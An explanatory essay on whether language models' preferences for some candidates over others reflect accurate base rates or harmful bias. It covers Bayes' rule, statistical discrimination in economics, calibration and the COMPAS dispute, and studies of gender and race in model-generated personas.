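# Bias or accurate base rates: how to judge a model's preference for some candidates over others

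## Base rates, bias and the choice between candidates

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by assigning probabilities to possible next words. Many of the tasks people give these models involve choosing among candidates, such as applicants for a job, people a pronoun might refer to, suspects in a story, or characters to invent. Models often favour candidates from some social groups over others. Some people regard this preference as a sound use of real statistics. Others call it harmful bias because the statistics are wrong, describe the wrong population, ignore the individual, or should not guide action even when they are true.

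Given the words "The nurse picked up the chart, and", a model will typically put a far higher probability on "she" than on "he". Models also make such guesses when the task doesn't call for them. In *ProText* (2026), a benchmark for how models handle gender in longer texts, models rewriting gender-neutral passages inserted "she" for a nurse and "he" for a doctor. Women made up 87.3% of employed registered nurses in the United States in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' table *Employed people by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity* (an eleven-month average, since the federal shutdown prevented data collection in October). A defender of the model can point to that figure, but a critic can reply that about one nurse in eight is a man and that nobody asked the model to guess the nurse's gender.

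### How predicting text produces associations

Training begins with a very large body of text. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that came next in the text. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token.

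Suppose that in the training text "she" follows a certain phrase about a nurse 90% of the time and "he" follows it 10% of the time. A model that puts probability p on "she" and 1 − p on "he" pays an average penalty of

−0.9 ln p − 0.1 ln(1 − p),

which is smallest at p = 0.9. An even split costs 0.69 per prediction, matching the text costs 0.33, and overshooting to 0.99 costs 0.47. Training therefore pushes the model towards the frequency in the text, and it penalises exaggeration as well as even-handedness. Nobody has to write a rule about nurses. The result is a learned association, a link between a group and a trait that the model has picked up in training, whether or not the link matches the world.

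As Fazelpour and Danks (2021) write in *Algorithmic bias*, nearly all machine learning yields models that partly mirror the statistics of past data. For a language model, the past data are things people wrote, and people don't mention things in proportion to how often they occur. A newspaper may specify "male nurse" but call a woman in the same job simply a "nurse". How closely the frequencies in text match the real ones is an empirical question, and the answer differs by occupation.

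Researchers can sometimes trace patterns in a model's output to its training text. *How far can bias go?* (2024) examines Dolma, the three-trillion-token text collection used to train an open model called OLMo. The researchers drew 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations, looked for sentences containing both the occupation and a gendered word, and compared these associations with the genders in OLMo's output. According to a summary by Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026), the model's output amplified the associations in the text.

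That may seem odd, given that the training penalty favours a match. One possible reason is how the system turns probabilities into words. A program that always prints the most likely word will turn a 90% probability of "she" into "she" every time. Many systems instead draw words at random, with a setting called temperature that sharpens or flattens the odds. At a temperature of 0.5, odds of 9 to 1 become 81 to 1. A model's internal probabilities can therefore match the right frequency while its outputs include hardly any men.

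The public seldom uses a model trained only to predict text. Developers first put this "base model" through post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions and norms and changes the frequencies again. Gadhia and colleagues followed a small version of OLMo 3, a later model in the same family, through three stages: imitation of example answers, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. At every stage they asked for short narratives about a worker in one of fifteen occupations, stating the person's education but not their gender, and had another model classify the character's gender. The odds of a female character were 2.31 times the base model's after the imitation stage, 2.77 times after the preference stage and 3.14 times at the end. If the base model wrote women half the time for an occupation,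 a 3.14-fold increase in the odds would raise that share to about 76%.

Yet the stereotypes persisted, with nurses and secretaries at the female end and carpenters and mechanics at the male end. Gadhia and colleagues also could not trace the rise to the example answers, where female words outnumbered male ones by only 7.7% and mentions of the fifteen occupations leaned male. They studied one model family, so the size of the shift may not carry over to others. Still, their result is a reason not to assume that a finished model's preference reflects its training text, let alone the labour market.

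### Base rates and Bayes' rule

A base rate is the share of a stated population that has a given trait, before one knows anything about the individual. The rate depends on the population. Women made up about 47% of all employed Americans in 2025 and 87.3% of registered nurses, and both numbers are base rates for being a woman.

The 87.3% is also a conditional probability within the whole workforce: the probability that a worker is a woman, given that the worker is a registered nurse. In general the probability of A given B is

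P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B),

and swapping A and B can change the answer enormously. Nearly nine in ten nurses are women, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics figures imply that only about one employed woman in 25 is a registered nurse. Someone who hears "nurse" has good evidence of gender. Someone who hears "woman" has learned very little about occupation.

Bayes' rule connects the two directions. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a hypothesis H is true divided by the probability that it is false. When evidence E arrives,

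P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)].

The new odds equal the old odds times the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often the evidence turns up when the hypothesis is true than when it is false.

Suppose one in ten of a factory's metal castings has a hidden crack. A scanner flags 90% of the cracked castings and, wrongly, 10% of the sound ones. The base rate gives starting odds of 1 to 9 that a casting is cracked. A flag multiplies those odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9, so a flagged casting has even odds of being cracked, a probability of 50%. Out of 1,000 castings, the scanner would flag 90 of the 100 cracked ones and 90 of the 900 sound ones. In a better factory, where only one casting in 100 is cracked, the starting odds are 1 to 99. A flag from the same scanner raises them to 1 to 11, a probability of about 8%.

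An inspector who ignored the base rate would treat the two flags alike and be badly wrong in at least one factory. But evidence about a particular casting can outweigh the base rate. If a second, equally accurate scanner with independent errors also flags a casting in the original factory, the odds rise from even to 9 to 1. Base rates and individual evidence both matter when the candidates are people, too.

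### Three meanings of "bias"

In statistics, bias is the systematic error in an estimate, measured as the average estimate minus the true value. Women make up 87.3% of US registered nurses. If someone asks a model for this figure a hundred times and the answers average 95%, the estimate has a bias of 7.7 percentage points. Answers that scatter widely but average 87.3% are imprecise but, in this sense, unbiased.

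In a broader usage, bias is any systematic departure from a chosen norm, whether or not that norm is the truth. The philosophers Fazelpour and Danks start from this neutral definition and point out that the same algorithm can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. Shan, Diana and Zhou (2025), in *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, scored 22 models by how far the pronouns they produced after prompts such as "My friend is a doctor" were from equal shares. Their index covers many pronouns, but in a simplified version with only "she" and "he", a model that wrote "she" for exactly 87.3% of nurses would score 0.72, and only an even split would score the full 1. Gadhia and colleagues instead compare their model with labour statistics, though they state that they do not consider those statistics a target for models to match.

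In everyday speech, bias usually means unjust treatment, where a person gets less than they are due because of the group they belong to. This could fall under the broader usage, since justice is also a norm. But to call a model biased in the everyday sense is to accuse it of injustice, and measuring how far its choices are from equal shares does not establish that they are unjust.

A model can be biased in one of these senses without being biased in another. If it reports that 80% of nurses are women, when the correct figure is 87.3%, it makes a statistical error but may wrong nobody. A hospital's screening model that marks down a male applicant because 87.3% of nurses are women uses the correct figure but, most people would say, treats him unjustly. A milder case appears in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of the internal workings of Claude 3 Sonnet, now an old model. Asked to complete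 "I asked the nurse a question, and", the model offered five endings, three with "she" and two with "he". Five endings are far too few to measure a rate, but if the 60% held over thousands of replies, it would be 27 points below the female share of the profession and 10 points above equality, and it would be hard to name anyone the model had treated unjustly.

Much writing on the subject does not distinguish between the meanings of "bias". Birhane (2026), in the encyclopedia entry *Algorithmic Bias*, defines the term as covering "prejudicial, discriminatory, unjust, inaccurate, or otherwise disparate" performance or outcomes. This is a fair record of how people use the word, and Birhane notes that researchers have no agreed definition of fairness either. But people can then treat evidence about one of these properties as if it settled another, without arguing for the connection. A critic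 shows that outcomes are disparate and concludes that they are unjust, or a defender shows that a rate is accurate and concludes that no injustice took place.

### Four things a model might be doing

Whether a base rate helps depends on the task, and the debate often runs four tasks together.

Sometimes the user wants a group statistic. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) includes prompts of this kind, such as a request for the percentages of male doctors and male nurses in the United States who perform surgery. These prompts have a right answer, so the obvious check is for bias in the statistical sense. A model that adjusted the figures towards equality would misinform the user.

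Judging a fact about one real person is different. In another prompt from the same study, a man and a woman work at the same hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse, and the model must give the probability of each arrangement. The labour statistics allow a rough answer. Women are 87.3% of registered nurses and 41.7% of physicians outside surgery, radiology and emergency medicine. If the hospital resembles the country and chance alone picked the pair, the odds that the man is the doctor are 0.583 × 0.873 to 0.417 × 0.127, or about 9.6 to 1, a probability of roughly 91%. That is a reasonable estimate, but the woman would still be the doctor about one time in eleven. An assistant can report that probability, but if it calls the man "Doctor", it asserts a fact about two people, one of whom may have good reason to object. Often the assistant doesn't need to choose. In the *ProText*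 rewriting task, for example, a model could have kept "they".

An accurate base rate can be irrelevant to allocating a good such as a job, a loan or a place on a course. An employer hiring a nurse needs to predict who will nurse well, not guess the applicant's gender. The 87.3% figure describes who holds the job now, which depends on who trained for it, who applied and whom earlier employers chose. A model that infers "this woman is the better candidate" from "most nurses are women" confuses the probability that a nurse is a woman with the probability that a woman will nurse well. Some group statistics do bear on performance, and the harder disputes concern those. Even then, an error harms the applicant, unlike an error in a table of percentages.

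When a model invents a nurse for a story, the nurse has no gender until the story gives one, so no single choice can be mistaken. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, had Claude 3.5 Haiku write love stories about a nurse. When the opening gave no gender, the model defaulted to a woman in a heterosexual relationship. When the opening made the nurse male, the model wrote more same-sex couples, but in some stories that began with the nurse "and his partner" it still made the nurse a woman. Those stories fail on any view, because they contradict their openings. Any complaint about the others has to be about the whole collection, and it needs a target distribution, meaning the mix of groups that someone thinks the outputs should have for a stated purpose. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) compares invented workers in 41 occupations with US labour statistics. A publisher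 of children's books might prefer equal shares, and a novelist writing about a ward in 1950 might want neither.

The same preference for "she" can therefore be a correct report, a reasonable but fallible guess, an irrelevance or a habit of storytelling, depending on the task. For each task, we need to ask whether the association behind the preference is true, whether it describes the right population, whether it still adds information once we know facts about the individual, and whether it is a permissible ground for the choice. Auditors commonly use a quicker check called the counterfactual test, in which they change only the candidate's group, or a sign of it such as a name, and see whether the model's choice changes. If it does, the group or the sign of it affected the output, but whether it should have done so depends on the four questions above.

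## The argument that favouring the likelier candidate is accurate, not biased

In the hospital example, with one doctor and one nurse, the probability that the man is the doctor was about 91%. A model that must name the doctor with no other information will be right about 91 times in 100 if it always names the man. If it names the man at random 91% of the time and the woman 9% of the time, as a system that samples its words does, it will be right about 84 times (0.91 × 0.91 + 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.84). If it picks each person half the time, it will be right about 50 times. A defender of the model can therefore say that its preference for the man is simply accurate.

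The defence needs four premises:

1. The learned association matches the world.
2. It comes from the population that matters for the task.
3. It still adds information once we know the facts about the individual.
4. Accuracy is what the decision should serve.

If all four premises hold, favouring the likelier candidate is accurate and therefore not biased. The first three together amount to the claim that knowing the candidate's group improves the prediction, and they rule out bias in the statistical sense. The fourth is a claim about values, and the argument needs it to reach any conclusion about bias in the everyday sense. The next four sections test the premises in order. The best support for the argument as a whole comes from the economics of hiring and a dispute about predicting crime.

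### Dislike and inference

This argument defends what economists call statistical discrimination, in which employers treat people differently by group because they take group membership as a sign of something else, usually productivity. Taste-based discrimination instead comes from liking or disliking the group itself.

In *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, Onuchic (2022) traces the taste-based theory to a 1957 model by the economist Gary Becker. In the model, Black and white workers are equally productive, but employers dislike hiring Black workers, some more than others. The more prejudiced employers give up profit to avoid hiring them. Kenneth Arrow objected that this should not last, because employers without the dislike can hire equally good workers at lower wages, and competition should eventually drive the prejudiced ones out of business. Later economists replied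 that looking for work takes time. If some employers refuse to hire Black workers, a Black applicant has less to gain from searching further and will accept a lower wage, so even unprejudiced employers can offer less.

Statistical discrimination does not require an employer to dislike any group. Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow each proposed a version in the early 1970s. In Phelps's version, the employer cannot see how productive an applicant will be, so uses the applicant's group to help estimate it. In Arrow's version, the groups can start out alike, and employers' expectation of a difference helps create it.

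If an employer could see every applicant's productivity perfectly, taste-based discrimination would continue but statistical discrimination would stop, because knowing an applicant's group would add no information. A similar check makes sense for a language model ranking job applications, although it has no dislikes in the ordinary sense. If the model favours one group just as strongly when the applications show who is better qualified, nobody can defend the preference as a prediction.

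### Phelps's formula

Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, put Phelps's model into a convenient form. Each applicant has a true level of skill, which the employer can't see, and a test score equal to that skill plus random error. Skill and error both follow a bell-shaped (normal) distribution. The employer's best estimate of the applicant's skill is then

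estimate = (1 − r) × group mean + r × test score,

where r is the test's reliability, the share of the variation in a group's scores that comes from real differences in skill. If r is 0, the test is pure noise and everyone gets the group mean. If r is 1, the score settles the matter and the group drops out.

Suppose one group averages 60 and another 50, and an applicant from each scores 70. The estimates are 65 and 60 if the test's reliability is 0.5, and 69 and 68 if it is 0.9. The gap between the estimates for two applicants with the same score is always 1 − r times the difference between the group means, so the more reliable test shrinks it from five points to one. To match the other applicant's 70, an applicant from the lower-scoring group would need an 80 on the less reliable test but just over 71 on the more reliable one.

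The reasoning is the same as in Bayes' rule, with the group mean as the base rate and the test score as the information about the individual. A score of 70 is further above the second group's mean than the first's, so luck probably accounts for more of it, and the formula lowers it further.

An employer who refuses to consider the group must still estimate the skill of a person who scores 70. On the poorer test, people with that score have an average skill of 65 in one group and 60 in the other, so any single estimate will be wrong for at least one group. An estimate of 62.5 would underrate the first group by 2.5 points and overrate the second by the same amount. This strongly supports using base rates, because if the group difference is real and the test is poor, ignoring the group also produces systematic errors that depend on a person's group.

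Aigner and Cain go further and deny that an employer who pays people by this formula is discriminating in the economic sense. By their definition, a group suffers discrimination when its average pay is out of proportion to its average productivity, and paying by an unbiased estimate keeps the two in proportion. But individuals can still lose out. If two people with a true skill of 70 each took the poorer test many times, one person's estimates would average 65 and the other's 60, purely because of their groups. Aigner and Cain recognise that equally able people will receive different pay and regard some such inequality as inevitable when tests are imperfect, but the person estimated at 60 might reasonably call it discrimination.

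Groups can fare differently even if their averages are equal. Suppose both groups average 60, but the test has a reliability of 0.9 for the first and 0.5 for the second. An applicant who scores 80 gets an estimate of 78 in the first group and 70 in the second, while one who scores 40 gets 42 in the first and 50 in the second. Average pay is the same in both groups, but high scorers in the second group are paid less than people with the same score in the first. This was plausible when Aigner and Cain wrote, since they cite evidence that the Scholastic Aptitude Test, used for college admissions, predicted grades less reliably for Black students than for white ones.

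The formula assumes that the employer knows the true group means. Aigner and Cain justify this assumption by arguing that, under competition, a firm that keeps misjudging workers should lose money to firms that judge them correctly. A language model faces no such pressure, because next-word training never checks a guess about an applicant against that person's later job performance. Economists have also become less confident that employers judge groups correctly. Onuchic describes a model by Bohren, Imas and Rosenberg in which evaluators can form false beliefs about a group because they rely partly on reports from earlier evaluators who may have been biased.

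The employer also does not have to accept the test's reliability as given. Onuchic points out that in many newer models employers choose how to learn about workers, in reply to an imagined cynical reader of Phelps who concludes that statistical discrimination is efficient and pointless to fight. In the example, paying for the better test removes four-fifths of the gap. An employer can therefore make the best possible estimate from poor evidence and still be at fault for not collecting better evidence.

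### Calibration and the COMPAS dispute

Many prediction tools give a probability rather than an estimate of skill. For them, the closest counterpart to Phelps's accurate estimate is calibration. A tool is calibrated if, among people to whom it gives a score of 70%, about 70% have the trait, and the same holds for every score and every group. In symbols,

P(trait | score = s, group = g) = s

for every score s that the tool gives and every group g.

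The best-known dispute about calibration concerns COMPAS, a tool that many US courts have used to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Its predictions draw on a questionnaire about matters such as earlier arrests, employment and housing, but not race. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, the journalists found that the tool wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants, and mislabelled white defendants as low risk more often than Black defendants. Northpointe, COMPAS's developer, replied that its predictions were equally accurate for both groups. Other researchers found that, at each score, roughly the same percentage of Black and white defendants had reoffended. *Is calibration a fairness requirement*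 (Loi and Heitz, 2022) also describes the tool as calibrated between the groups "to a reasonable degree".

Both sides could be right about the numbers, because they were measuring different things. ProPublica's complaint was about the false positive rate, which is the number of false positives divided by the number of actual negatives. Here, that means the share of people who did not reoffend whom the tool had labelled high risk. (The Stanford Encyclopedia entry mistakenly divides by everyone whom the tool predicted to reoffend.)

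Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 defendants. In Group A, 50% will reoffend, and in Group B, 20% will. A risk tool gives each defendant a score of either 60% or 10%, and the court treats 60% as high risk. If the tool is calibrated, each group's average score equals its base rate, so 800 people in Group A must score 60%, but only 200 in Group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who score 60% | 800 | 200 |
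| … and reoffend | 480 | 120 |
| … and don't reoffend (false positives) | 320 | 80 |
| People who score 10% | 200 | 800 |
| … and reoffend (false negatives) | 20 | 80 |
| … and don't reoffend | 180 | 720 |
| False positive rate | 320/500 = 64% | 80/800 = 10% |
| False negative rate | 20/500 = 4% | 80/200 = 40% |

The scores are calibrated in both groups, meaning that 60% of the people who score 60% reoffend, as do 10% of those who score 10%. Yet someone who will never reoffend has a 64% chance of being labelled high-risk in Group A, compared with 10% in Group B. Dividing the false positives by everyone labelled high-risk, as in the encyclopedia entry, would give 40% for both groups and hide this disparity.

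A little algebra shows why this is hard to avoid. Let p be a group's base rate, V the share of high-risk labels that turn out to be correct, and m the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses. Then

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − V)/V × (1 − m).

For Group A this gives 1 × 0.667 × 0.96 = 0.64, and for Group B 0.25 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 0.10. Even if V and m were equal between the groups, different base rates would make the first factor differ. The false positive rates would then differ too, unless the tool produced no false positives or caught no reoffenders.

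Kleinberg and colleagues, and separately Chouldechova, proved results of this kind soon after the COMPAS story. Hedden (2021) summarises them in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*. For tools that give probabilities, calibration conflicts with the requirement that people with the same outcome get the same average score in each group. In the example, people who don't reoffend average 42% in Group A and 15% in Group B. Both properties can hold only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. The literature calls this the impossibility result, although it rules out only a combination of statistical properties. Some weaker properties are compatible. For example, Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, define a relaxed form of calibration that can coexist with equal error rates.

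The court in the example could equalise the false positive rates by treating the groups differently. To bring Group A's rate down to 10%, it could draw lots among the 800 people who score 60% and treat only 125 of them as high risk. It would then miss 425 of the group's 500 reoffenders. Everyone in Group B with the same score would still get the high-risk label. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that the principle of treating like cases alike doesn't settle the matter, because "like" could mean having the same probability of reoffending or in fact behaving the same way.

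In the hospital example, the man is the doctor in about 910 of 1,000 pairs and the woman in about 90. A language model that gives the man a probability of 91% is calibrated for these pairs. If it must choose and always names the man, it is right in about 910 pairs and wrong in about 90. No other rule makes fewer mistakes with the same information, but all of these mistakes are in pairs where the woman is the doctor.

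### Hedden's defence of calibration

Hedden argues that unequal error rates do not in themselves make a predictive tool unfair. In his imaginary case, each person gets a coin labelled with its chance of landing heads and is then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. An algorithm reads the label, reports that chance as the person's score, and predicts heads if it is above 50%. The algorithm does not use the room, so surely nobody in either room has grounds for complaint.

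Now suppose Room A contains 12 people with 75% coins and 8 with 12.5% coins, while Room B contains 10 with 60% coins and 10 with 40% coins. If the coins land exactly as often as their labels suggest, ten people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. But the false positive rate is 30% in Room A and 40% in Room B, and the false negative rates are 10% and 40%. The error rates differ because Room B has more people whose coins are close to even. Hedden checks eleven proposed statistical conditions for fairness and finds that this algorithm violates all of them except calibration.

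Hedden also argues directly for calibration. If a tool is miscalibrated, the same score indicates a different probability in each group, so anyone who takes the scores at face value in effect treats people differently because of their group. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, similarly connects equal predictive accuracy with a score meaning the same thing for each group.

Calibration can even require a tool to use group membership. In a variation on the case, the coins have no labels, but everyone in Room A has a 10% coin and everyone in Room B has a 30% coin. The only way to give calibrated scores is to base them on the room. Hedden leans towards accepting this and giving up the rule that a fair tool must ignore groups, which is close to what the defender of base rates wants.

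But the coin case is unusually simple, because the label gives each person's exact chance and the rooms have no history. Hedden admits that the case is unrealistic but points out that one fair algorithm with unequal error rates is enough to show that equal error rates are not necessary for fairness. Di Bello and Gong, quoted in Stewart's *The Ideals Program in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), reply that unequal error rates may still be unfair when scores do not track people's real chances. COMPAS has no labels that give people's exact chances, so the coin case can't show that it is fair. Hedden does not claim otherwise, and accepts that unequal error rates may be evidence of unfairness.

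Stewart also gives an example to show how weak a requirement calibration is. In it, two of three Black people and one of three white people have some trait. A tool that gives every Black person a score of 2/3 and every white person 1/3 is perfectly calibrated, even though it doesn't distinguish between people within either group. The Black person without the trait has an obvious complaint. A tool can therefore be calibrated while relying purely on a stereotype, as long as the stereotype matches the group rates. Hedden allows for this, claiming only that calibration may be necessary for fairness and is probably not sufficient.

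In *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024), Hu argues against the idea that calibrated scores mean the same thing for everyone. Hu imagines a tool that gives a score of 8, meaning an 80% chance of some outcome, to equal numbers of people in eight groups that differ by race, age and sex. The tool is calibrated by race and by age, but among people who score 8, the outcome occurs for 92.5% of men and 67.5% of women. Emily, a white 20-year-old woman, has a score of 8. Among people with her score, the rate is 80% for white people, 80% for 20-year-olds, 67.5% for women and 70% for white women aged 20. Calibration by race doesn't determine which of these rates is Emily's probability.

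Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Every person belongs to many groups with different rates, and someone has to decide which rate applies. Calibrating the tool for more groups helps, but only a perfect predictor can be calibrated for every group. The people an imperfect tool gets wrong are themselves a group, and the tool is miscalibrated for them.

Hu objects to the step from "this tool is calibrated by race" to "this person's score is right for them", and extends the objection to other group statistics, but doesn't claim that calibration is worthless. The objection is also a problem for anyone defending a model's use of base rates. A candidate belongs to many groups, so the defender has to justify using the rate for the candidate's gender instead of another group's.

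### Base rate tracking

Benjamin Eva proposes a different condition, under which fairness requires attention to base rates. *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition* (Eva, 2024) restates the condition as saying that the difference between two groups' average scores should equal the difference between their base rates. The scores in the COMPAS-style example meet this condition because the groups' average scores, 50% and 20%, match their base rates.

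The condition requires that scores neither exaggerate nor understate the difference between groups. They should not exaggerate it because only a real difference can justify a difference in treatment. Eva thinks the requirement not to understate it is just as well supported. If women reoffended much less often than men, it would be unfair to women to predict that both would reoffend at similar rates. On this view, a tool that makes the groups' scores more equal can be unfair to the group with the lower risk.

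*An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) proves that base rate tracking is strictly weaker than calibration, because every calibrated tool satisfies it but so do some miscalibrated tools. Base rate tracking still conflicts with equal error rates outside trivial cases, so weakening calibration to base rate tracking does not avoid the impossibility result.

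Hu discusses one of Eva's own examples, in which an algorithm scores drivers for accident risk by their credit rating alone. It gives 5% to drivers with good credit and 10% to drivers with bad credit. Among young drivers, the true risk is 3.75% whatever their credit. Among old drivers, it is 2.5% with good credit and 5% with bad. If the four groups are the same size, young and old drivers have the same average score and the same average risk, so the algorithm satisfies base rate tracking, and Eva judges it fair to both age groups. Hu disagrees, because the matching averages hide errors that matter a great deal to individual drivers. An old driver with good credit gets the same score as a young driver whose risk is 50% higher, and it is little comfort to the old driver that those with bad credit are scored leniently compared with young drivers. The algorithm also gives young drivers different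 scores depending on their credit, although credit makes no difference to their risk.

Another objection is to Eva's view that treating unequal risks as equal is unfair. The Stanford Encyclopedia, citing the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, gives the example of airport security. Passengers are not equally likely to carry a forbidden item, yet airports scan everyone's bags, and many people see this as fair because it ignores the differences. They see extra searches for high-risk passengers as unfair.

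Eva could reply that base rate tracking applies to predictions, and that an airport can estimate risk accurately while screening everyone. This reply defends base rate tracking as a standard for scores by separating what we should predict from what we should do. The argument for favouring the likelier candidate then needs its fourth premise to connect the two.

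## Do models' learned associations match real rates?

The argument for favouring the likelier candidate holds only if the model's learned association matches real rates. Training pushes a model towards the frequencies in its text, which may differ from real rates, and the model's choices may not accurately reflect what it learned.

### Why text differs from the world

Writers who specify "male nurse" but not "female nurse" leave out what they expect readers to assume, which can make women's share of nurses look much smaller in text than it is. If a newspaper mentions the gender of all 13 men among a hospital's 100 nurses but only 29 of the 87 women, women make up 69% of the nurses whose gender appears in print, rather than 87%. Other writers overstate women's share. A novelist who needs a nurse for one scene may make the character a woman by default, and if every novelist does this, all fictional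 nurses will be women.

Sexual orientation may be an example of the first kind of distortion. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025) had four models write profiles of people from cues such as a name. When the name was the only cue, the models made most of the people gay or bisexual, although most real people are heterosexual. Claude 3.5 Sonnet didn't make anyone with a Hispanic name heterosexual. But when the prompt called the person a Baby Boomer, at least 98% of each model's profiles were heterosexual. One possible reason for the name-only results is that writers seldom say that someone is heterosexual, so text that mentions an orientation usually mentions a different one. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation, and post-training could also be responsible.

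Training text also goes out of date. Suppose women held 10% of the jobs in some profession when half of the text was written, and 40% when the other half was. Even if every author was accurate, the average share across the text would be 25%, which is 15 points below the current 40%. A model can learn to tell the periods apart, but a prompt without a date gives little indication of which one applies.

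Some groups also get more coverage than others. *Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024), an early study of this problem, counted how often the names of 89 diseases appeared near words for racial and ethnic groups in the Pile, a large text collection used to train open models. White people were mentioned most often for 87 of the diseases. The counts are rough, because the researchers could not filter out phrases such as "white blood cells". White people are also the largest group in the United States, so there are more White patients to write about. But Indigenous people often had the highest rate in the official figures, which were available for 15 of the diseases. A group can therefore be mentioned most often because it has the most patients, even when another group is at higher risk.

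Chen and colleagues then took models trained only on the Pile and measured the probability they gave to sentences such as "[disease] patients are usually [group] in America". The models' rankings of the groups had almost no correlation with real disease rates. Some mismatch was to be expected, since such a sentence describes which group makes up most of the patients, while the official figures give the risk within each group. The largest Llama 2 model, which had other training data, also ranked the groups differently depending on the language of the sentence. This is harder to justify, because American disease rates do not depend on the language used. The model ranked Black people first for 70 of the 89 diseases in English and for all 89 in Spanish, but ranked White people first for all 89 in Chinese and French.

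A model can even learn a stereotype from text that criticises it. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, argue that models can acquire a bias from reports that correctly describe it as a bias, so scientific papers on the subject may be self-fulfilling. In their experiments on economic choices, GPT-4o and Qwen copied other people's reported behaviour even when the reports made clear that it didn't reflect those people's preferences. The experiments did not test social groups, but the same worry applies to them, because an article attacking the belief that women are bad at mathematics contains many of the same word pairings as an article defending it.

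### How choosing words exaggerates

A low temperature, as the nurse example showed, can exaggerate a preference even when the model's probabilities are right. At temperature T, the system raises each option's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With two options, the chance of choosing the one with probability p is

p^(1/T) / [p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)].

Suppose a model gives "she" a probability of 70% and "he" 30%. At a temperature of 1, the system prints "she" 70% of the time. At 0.5, the share rises to 84% (0.49/(0.49 + 0.09)), and if the system always takes the top option, it prints "she" every time. At a temperature of 2, the share falls to 60%. The same learned association can therefore look exaggerated, accurate or muted depending on the sampling settings, which don't change what the model learned.

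Always choosing the most likely option makes sense when guessing about one person, but doing so across a thousand stories leaves out the 30% entirely and misrepresents the population.

Temperature cannot change which option is more likely. If a group makes up 10% of an occupation but 95% of the examples a model generates, and the model picks the group in a single step, the model must have learned something other than the real rate.

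### Invented workers in 41 occupations

Language software linked gender with jobs long before chatbots. In a 2016 study, word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words around it, produced the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker". This result showed an association, but not how closely its strength matched the actual gender split in those jobs.

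van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Race and Gender in LLM-Generated Personas*, made that comparison for newer models. They asked GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral Medium to generate a profile of a worker in the United States, including gender and ethnicity, for each of 41 occupations. Three of the models wrote 10,000 profiles per occupation and DeepSeek wrote 1,000. (That comes to about 1.27 million, although the paper gives the total as over 1.5 million.) The researchers then compared the workers with 2023 figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

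Their method separates two kinds of error. A model might exaggerate, making female-dominated jobs more female and male-dominated jobs more male. Or it might add women everywhere. In simplified form, the researchers fitted the line

log-odds in output = a + b × (log-odds in reality − log-odds in the median occupation),

where log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, and the median occupation is the middle one when jobs are ranked by the group's real share. The intercept, a, gives the model's share for that middle occupation, and comparing it with the real share reveals a general shift. The slope, b, is 1 if the model reproduces the differences between occupations and more than 1 if it exaggerates them.

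Suppose one occupation is 70% women, another is 30% women, and the median is 50%. A model with a slope of 2 and no shift would give 84% and 16%. A model with a slope of 1 and an upward shift could also give 84% for the first occupation, but it would then give 50% for the second. An auditor who checked only the first occupation could not tell the two models apart. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the log-odds, so it would produce the 84% and 16% result.

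The table gives the results for the four models together. The first column of figures is a plain average over occupations. The other columns come from the fitted line, and the shares were calculated from its published intercepts and shifts.

| Group | Average gap from real share | Real share, median occupation | Models' share, median occupation | Slope minus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | −31 points | 79% | 47% | +1.13 |
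| Black | −9 points | 11% | 0.3% | −0.89 |
| Hispanic | +17 points | 18% | 28% | +0.43 |
| Asian | +12 points | 4% | 8% | +2.10 |
| Women | slightly positive | 36% | 30% | +0.17 |

The models hardly ever produced Black workers in ordinary occupations, whatever their real share, and concentrated them in a few jobs such as security guard and bus driver. The slope for Black workers therefore doesn't show that the models stereotype them less.

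The White shortfall is harder to interpret because, in US labour statistics, Hispanic people can be of any race and most also count as White. If a model labels a worker only as "Hispanic", that worker isn't counted in its White total. This difference could explain much of the White shortfall, but not the Hispanic surplus or the near absence of Black workers.

The clearest stereotype was of housekeepers. All four models made almost every housekeeper Hispanic, when the real share is about 48 points lower, or roughly half. A system that always picks the most likely option would exaggerate the share in much the same way. But that can't explain Mistral's Hispanic share for nurses, which was 90 points too high. The real share must therefore be 10% or less, and no temperature setting turns a minority that small into an overwhelming majority.

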